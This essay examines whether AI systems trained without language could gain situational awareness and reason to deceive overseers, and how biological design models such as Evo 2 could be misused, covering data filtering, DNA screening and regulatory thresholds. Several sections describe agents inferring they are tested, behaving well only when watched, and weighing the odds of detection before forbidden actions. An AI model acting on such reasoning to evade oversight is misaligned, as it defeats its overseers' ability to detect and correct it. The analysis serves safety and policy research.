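Some machines already learn about themselves without language. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, placed a robot arm among five cameras and let it move at random. They recorded the angles of its joints and the space that the arm filled, then trained a neural network to answer one kind of question:

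f(x, q) = whether the point x lies inside the robot's body when its joints are at angles q

To plan a movement, the robot can use the model to check which joint angles would put its body where an obstacle stands, and avoid them. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, which would be one centimetre in a workspace a metre across. It also let the robot detect, locate and recover from damage.

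In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) needed much less equipment. Their robot learned its shape, and how its motor commands changed its position, from a short video of its own movements. They compare this to a person watching their reflection in a mirror. The robot could then plan its movements, detect changes to its body, and adapt to them.

These are real self-models, but they cover only the body. The function f takes a place and a set of joint angles as inputs, and has no input for how the robot came to exist. If an engineer replaces part of the arm with a longer piece, the robot can detect that its prediction no longer matches the camera image. The mismatch would look the same if the part had bent in a collision. The robot would need experience of engineers to learn that one was responsible.

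### What training might reveal about itself

Situational awareness consists of several pieces of knowledge, and some are easier to get without text than others. An agent might notice that its world keeps returning to the same starting state. It might also notice that it has changed. For example, it might remember that it used to avoid a corridor, then earned a reward there, and now tends to enter it. After enough of these experiences, a capable agent could work out that what it does now affects what it will be inclined to do later.

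That is close to knowing that one is being trained, which may be the most important knowledge for strategic deception. An agent that knew rewards were changing its inclinations, and wanted to preserve them, would have the reason Carlsmith describes for performing well now and pursuing its goals later. It would not need to know the term "reinforcement learning" or that a company was running the process.

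Most current agents could not find out what they are, because they keep no memories from one attempt to the next. Training changes the network's weights, but the agent has no record of what it was like before. The continuous streams of experience that Silver and Sutton propose would remove that barrier. Long memory would make agents more useful and also give them evidence about their own training.

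The table lists where an agent without text might get each piece of knowledge. Only the first row is based on experiments, and the others are judgements about what a highly capable learner could do.

| Knowledge | Possible source without text | Available in a sealed simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Where its body is and what it can do | Its own movements | Yes |
| That rewards change its later behaviour | Long memory of its own past choices | Possibly |
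| That its world is artificial | Regularities, or comparison with another world | Difficult |
| That people built it and can switch it off | Watching people and machines | No |
| How a company tests and releases AI systems | Very long observation, or being told | No |

### Sealed worlds

The last column matters because Jacob Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes sealed simulations as a safety measure. It suggests training agents in simulated worlds that contain no information about ours, and watching how they treat each other before releasing any of them. An agent that has never heard of computers or AI laboratories should not suspect a test, so it would have no reason to fake good behaviour. However, it would also lack knowledge that would make it useful, since an agent from a world without electricity could not repair a web server.

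Cannell's proposal restricts information about our world, not language. The inhabitants of a simulated village could talk all day about harvests and quarrels without learning anything about AI, while silent security footage from a laboratory shows people switching machines off. If situational awareness is the danger, the footage is the riskier training material. Yet under the argument from language, a model trained on the footage would be exempt and one trained on the villagers' conversations would not. Inspectors can search for language, but it is only a proxy for the knowledge that matters.

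A capable agent might still work out that its world is a simulation. It could notice that distances always come in exact multiples of some unit, or that distant objects have less detail until it approaches them. Bayes' rule gives the effect of such evidence E:

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E if simulated) / P(E if not simulated)

If the agent starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it is in a simulation, and finds three independent regularities that are each ten times more likely in a simulation than outside one, the odds rise to even.

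But the agent needs some basis for that factor of ten. People find exact units of distance suspicious in a video game because they have seen a world that lacks them. An agent that has only known the simulation has no such comparison, and would probably treat the regularities as laws of physics. It would also need the idea of a simulation, which it could hardly have before its world contained something like a computer. It therefore seems possible for a very capable agent, especially one that can build machines, to infer that it is in a simulation, but much harder than the objection suggests.

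An agent that inferred it was in a simulation would not know what its makers wanted, but it might still behave well in case somebody was judging it, which would invalidate the test. A simulation with visible glitches could therefore give false reassurance even about an agent with no specific knowledge of AI.

Cannell's method faces a more practical difficulty once the agent leaves the simulation. To be useful, the agent has to learn about the real world, which gives it something to compare the simulation with. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. If so, developers cannot avoid the difficulty by finishing the agent's training in a simulation and then switching learning off.

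### When "no language in training" stops being true

A warehouse robot that learned everything in a wordless simulation would clearly be a non-language model when it started work. What happens after that would depend on whether it kept learning.

If developers freeze the robot's weights, it may still hear people talking and see labels on boxes, but training won't turn those experiences into lasting knowledge. It might hold some information in a running memory for a while, but clearing that memory every night would return the robot to its original state, so an inspection before release would remain informative.

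If the robot keeps learning, speech soon becomes useful to it. When someone shouts "stop", its motors often cut out a moment later, so the sound helps it predict the cutout. It has learned a cue, as a dog learns the word "walk". It may then find that certain sounds predict which shelf people will go to, and that printed labels predict what is in a box. From there it could learn that "engineer" and "Tuesday" together predict several hours without work. It could learn all this without anyone setting out to teach it English, because predicting the people around it earns reward and their words are the most readily available evidence of what they will do.

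In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that a neural network can start learning what words mean from little data. They trained it on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one young child, along with transcripts of what adults said to the child. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Understanding a conversation about safety tests would take much more than matching "ball" to a ball, and the transcripts had already separated the speech into words. But a fleet of robots could collect 61 hours of experience in minutes.

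Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports on a talk by Silver. A caption describes Silver's approach as "machines that learn like babies". Babies learn a great deal before they can speak, including how to get an adult's attention, but they soon learn to speak because the adults who look after them talk.

Under the definition used here, the warehouse robot stops being a non-language model with the first weight update that draws on speech or text, even though it understands almost nothing yet. Its situational awareness would come later, perhaps much later. The earlier date is better for a pause because inspectors can establish it from the training records. An exemption would then have to be limited either to frozen models or to models whose developers keep language out of every update after release, which would be very hard in a workplace full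 of people.

Other developers also want models that keep learning. According to The Decoder, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then founded Core Automation, considers continued learning one of the last missing pieces of true AI. Much of this research aims to keep models training indefinitely, which would make their training data an unreliable guide to what they know.

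### Whether such agents would have reason to deceive

To deceive strategically, an agent needs a motive as well as knowledge about its overseer. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would give an AI that motive. Byrnes has worked for years on the safety of agents that learn from reward and plan with a world model. He says over 90% of researchers in the field neglect this subject in favour of language models. He expects the plan to produce a powerful AI "a bit like a human sociopath", which would cooperate with people while that served its interests and betray them once it did not.

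His concern is with the rewards. Heart rates, exam results and expressions of satisfaction are all outward signs of what people want, and an agent can produce the signs in other ways. The fitness agent could tamper with the step counter, or wear its user down until they report being satisfied. Its developers would penalise it when they found out. But the penalty depends on their finding out, and simple arithmetic shows what that teaches. If a forbidden action gains g in reward, and getting caught costs c and happens with probability p, the action pays on average whenever

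g − p · c > 0, that is, whenever p < g / c

With g = 1 and c = 20, the agent gains from any forbidden action that its overseers have less than a 5% chance of noticing. An agent that learns never to take forbidden actions therefore gets less reward than one that learns to estimate p. This is the same problem as the absent supervisor, except that the gridworld agents could read the supervisor's presence directly from a signal. A powerful agent would have to predict what its overseers will notice, and it would do that best with an accurate model of them.

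The calculation doesn't involve language, so Byrnes's argument suggests that removing text wouldn't remove the problem and might even make it worse. A language model has at least learned from text in which people act kindly and keep promises, and Tice and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AI make a model choose better actions. A superlearner would have no such examples. Instincts make most people care about others, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent reward function, which is the problem Byrnes is trying to solve.

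Silver and Sutton suggest a reply in their essay: an agent learning from experience could notice when its behaviour causes people concern or distress and change course, and people's reactions could gradually correct the reward itself. They also point out that experience in the physical world takes time, which would slow such an agent's progress. It is reasonable to hope that these things would help with mistakes people can see. But noticing human concern requires a model of what people notice and mind, and an agent could use the same model to avoid causing concern while doing what it liked. Which it did would depend on its goals, and Byrnes doubts that anybody can set those.

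A stronger reply is that agents do not necessarily pursue reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, so a trained agent may want something else, or nothing in particular. The CoinRun agent fits this view, since it ran past the coin that had earned it every reward. An agent might likewise learn a habit of leaving step counters alone without ever calculating p. Experience with existing systems also suggests that a motive is not enough. The red soldiers in Rescue the General had a motive to disguise themselves, but learned to do so only when the researchers rewarded disguise directly.

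How reassuring this is depends on the agent. Habits explain the behaviour of a network that reacts to what is on the screen, but they explain less as an agent gets better at planning and keeps learning from the results. Such an agent will sooner or later come across cases where the forbidden action was rewarded, and it can reason from those cases to new ones. Byrnes's conclusion that such agents would be callous goes further than the evidence, because nobody has built one to examine. His narrower point, that punishing only what overseers detect gives an agent a reason to avoid detection, holds for any learner that can tell what they would detect. A superlearner in a sealed simulation could not tell this about its human overseers, but one that had worked beside them for a year might.

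## Misuse of biological design models, which needs no agency

Byrnes worries about agents that would have their own reasons to mislead people. Biological design models have no such reasons, but a person could use one to design something harmful and help cause a disaster. Scientists use these models to predict what a protein, a stretch of DNA or a drug molecule will do, and to propose new ones. The models learn from sequences and chemical structures, which contain nothing about overseers or AI companies.

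### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The organisers of a conference in Switzerland on how new technologies could affect chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, to talk about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had a program that generated candidate molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. To prepare for the talk, the researchers made the program reward predicted toxicity instead.

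The program generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). This took under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve people's health, and they wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

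Nobody made any of the molecules, so the exercise could not show how many would be as toxic as the program predicted, or how hard they would be to produce. But the researchers warned that many companies make chemicals to order, with few if any checks against new and extremely toxic ones.

The program did what its users asked, unlike the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. It arguably had a trace of agency, since it searched for molecules with a high score and found different ones when the score changed. But people chose the score, and all the program could do was add molecules to a list. It could not influence what anyone did with them.

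The useful and harmful abilities are also hard to separate. A program has to predict toxicity to steer chemists away from toxic molecules, and someone looking for a poison can use the same predictions.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

Developers can try to limit what a model learns by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The best-known example in biology is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, built with the chip company Nvidia and several universities. The model learned to predict the next nucleotide, or letter, in a stretch of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its training data contained 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). The developers published the data, code and weights, so anyone can run Evo 2 or train it further.

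In tests on a gene associated with breast cancer, the model Evo 2 distinguished harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy. Researchers also trained it further on the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, then used it to design new viruses of this kind. Arc Institute's 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports that 16 of the 285 designs they tested multiplied and slowed the growth of the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

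The update also reports that Breslow and colleagues found Evo 2 can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, without further training, and does so better than Qwen3 language models of similar size. Language models were known to have this ability, and researchers had assumed that it had something to do with human language. So at least one general ability of language models does not require language. But the main claim of the argument from language is about knowledge, and Evo 2 could not learn from patterns in DNA that a laboratory trained it.

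For safety reasons, the developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi, from Evo 2's training data. Their tests found that this made the model worse at modelling human viruses and predicting their properties. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random".

This is good evidence about the model as released, but not about what others could turn it into. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* finds that current filtering "may not be particularly effective", because further training can sometimes quickly recover what the developers left out, and some of the relevant information may already be in the model.

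Filtering looks better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing dangerous material before training made them over ten times more resistant to tampering than the best safeguards that developers add afterwards. This is compatible with the finding on biological models, because *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with other safeguards, which are easy to remove, while the study of biological models tested whether filtering is enough by itself. Filtering may also work less well on biological data, because living things share much of their biology and what a model learns about one group may carry over to another.

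The argument from language also relies on leaving natural language out of the training data, and other people could undo that exclusion too, for example by training a copy of Evo 2 on English text. An exemption for published models would therefore need to specify who is responsible for checking what others add to them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design does nothing until somebody makes it. Scientists commonly order DNA from companies that synthesise it, and these companies use software to check orders for known proteins of concern. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) describe this screening as sitting near "a material choke point". (The first author is Benjamin Trump, a researcher, not the US president.)

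Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. AI tools can produce altered versions of a known protein, so the researchers checked whether screening software would still recognise dangerous ones. The software missed thousands of variants. A team from several sectors then developed better algorithms, and screening providers began using them.

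The number of variants that passed screening shows that the software depended on a resemblance that AI tools could weaken. It does not measure how many usable weapons somebody could have ordered, because a variant that passes may not work as a protein. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the upgraded software detects only some AI-reformulated sequences and will need continual updates. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre sees a harder problem ahead in predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has created yet.

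Finding and narrowing this gap required no knowledge of the model's goals. The researchers tested the software that checks orders, and the same fix works whether an order comes from a student, a criminal or an automated laboratory.

### How misuse differs from loss of control

Misuse requires a person who intends harm, a model that helps, access to that model, and the means to make the product. Removing any one of these prevents the harm. Loss of control can happen even if every user is honest. It requires a system with its own goals, the competence to pursue them against resistance, and an opportunity to do so.

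The number of users matters much more for misuse. If each of N users independently has a probability p of being someone who would cause serious harm and could complete it, the chance that there is at least one such user is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 100,000 users and p at one in a million, this is about 10%. If the developer limited access to 1,000 people, it would fall to 0.1%, even if vetting did nothing to keep out bad actors. This is the reasoning behind the drug-discovery researchers' warning that "it only takes one bad apple". A system with its own goals could escape even if its developer had never given anyone else access, so limiting the number of users offers much less protection against loss of control.

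The same safeguards therefore do different work against the two risks:

| Safeguard | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training compute | Weak for narrow models, which can be harmful at modest size | Keeps systems from becoming competent enough, if competence depends on compute |
| Leaving data out of training | Reduces the help a model gives, until somebody trains it further | Useful if the data would have taught the system about its overseers |
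| Control of access | Strong while the developer keeps the weights private | Limited, since the system itself is the adversary |
| Screening of DNA orders | Makes known threats harder to produce | Closes one route to physical harm |

Access control is the most widely supported safeguard in biology. The drug-discovery researchers recommended that developers let outsiders use a model through an online service and provide its code and data only on request. They also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone who seemed to be developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers now restrict certain products for cybersecurity and biological research to vetted organisations. OpenAI has one such programme, Rosalind Biodefense, for developers and government partners who work on public health and defence against biological threats.

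Developers cannot take a model back once they publish its weights. Users have downloaded versions of Evo 2 more than 100,000 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the think tank's briefing on the report of the same name, says that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. A survey of 375 tools found that 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards.

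Releasing model weights also has benefits. Other researchers have adapted Evo 2 to study Alzheimer's disease and the genetics of farm animals, and outsiders could test how well its data exclusion works only because they had access to the model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct preparation for public-health emergencies and independent safety research. An argument for keeping weights private therefore has to be based on how dangerous the particular tool is.

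### The American threshold for biological models

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, treated one kind of non-language model more strictly than chatbots. It required companies to report to the US government on the most powerful models, including how they protected them and how the models performed in safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations for most models, but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

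Sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' treaty, but around ten weeks to reach 10^23 operations. The lower figure makes sense if the concern is misuse, because a biological model could be dangerous by being good at one thing, without the broad improvement a language model needs to become dangerous in many fields.

Evo 2 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Its larger version has 40 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so its training took about

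6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

That is about twenty times the order's threshold for biological models but only about 2% of its general one. It is also about twice the treaty's ceiling, so Evo 2 would need an exemption. European law would not presume Evo 2 to be a general-purpose model, because it generates no language. Evo 2 would also be exempt under the argument from language.

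Besides requiring reports, the order addressed both biological models and the DNA synthesis used to make what they design. It called for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study how AI could increase biological risks, including through models trained on biological data and through the government's own datasets on pathogens (Federal Register, 2023). It also called for a framework to encourage DNA companies to screen their orders, and for tests of how well the screening worked. Agencies that fund life sciences research had to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow the framework.

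President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Arc Institute released Evo 2 the following month. Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, relies largely on voluntary measures and deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It sets up a process through which developers may give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before release.

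Benjamin Trump and his co-authors think that 30 days may be enough to find and fix software flaws but is a poor measure of readiness for biological risks. Assessing those risks in a model can take weeks or months, and the people who understand them work in hospitals, universities and public-health laboratories around the world. Trump and colleagues propose an "embargo window", in which a developer that finds a worrying capability holds back the model until specific work, such as an independent audit or an update to DNA screening, is complete. A tested capability would trigger the embargo, whatever the model's name or size, and the developer would later have to publish what had changed during the embargo.

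The proposal would suit narrow models better than a compute threshold would, because it is based on what a model can do. But it depends on someone checking for the capability before release, and on the developer agreeing to wait. A mandatory version would need an authority to set the tests.

Rules on DNA orders could take effect without agreement about models. The Frontier Model Forum points to a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. These requirements would cover designs from already published models, which limits on future training cannot do.

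### Whether the tools still need expert users

A common reply to these worries is that biological design models are of little use to non-experts. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that many of them are hard to use, because users must choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical results. These steps produce only a design, not the biological material itself.

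The low success rate of the viruses that Evo 2 designed supports this reply. About 94% of the designs tested failed, even though the researchers had a well-equipped laboratory and the genome had only 11 genes. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, who developed the model, also write in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) that science still lacks the understanding to "intelligently compose new biological systems". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites a similar caution from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: general-purpose AI can now give detailed laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments, but it is very uncertain how much this increases the real danger, because producing an effective weapon still involves practical obstacles.

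The best counterevidence concerns language-model agents that operate the biological tools for their users. The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 assessment by the research organisation RAND, which found that such agents could already perform initial tasks in choosing and running several biological tools. It also cites RAND experiments published in July, which suggest that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

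These findings about software show that one kind of expertise is becoming less necessary, but not that a beginner can carry out the laboratory work, where lack of skill and equipment probably remains the main obstacle. That obstacle reduces the number of people who could cause harm, but it doesn't stop those who already have the training, such as scientists in a state weapons programme. The concern is that better tools could help them make something they could not have designed alone.

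Agents complicate the case for exempting biological models from a pause on language models. The pause would slow improvements in the help agents can give, which would reduce the risk from biological models without restricting them directly. But existing agents would remain available, and developers could keep making better biological tools for them to use.

Misuse and loss of control also become harder to tell apart when a language model runs the tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may increasingly carry out biological work with little human involvement, which could make harmful activity harder to detect or interrupt. An agent acting against people's intentions could use a biological model as a tool even if that model had no goals and no knowledge of its overseers, because the agent could supply both.

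Under the argument from language, Evo 2 would stay exempt even if it were connected to such an agent, because its training data would still contain no text. But the two together could do things that neither could do alone. A regulator who exempted biological models from a pause would therefore need separate rules on which systems may operate them, and screening for all orders, whether placed by a person or a program.
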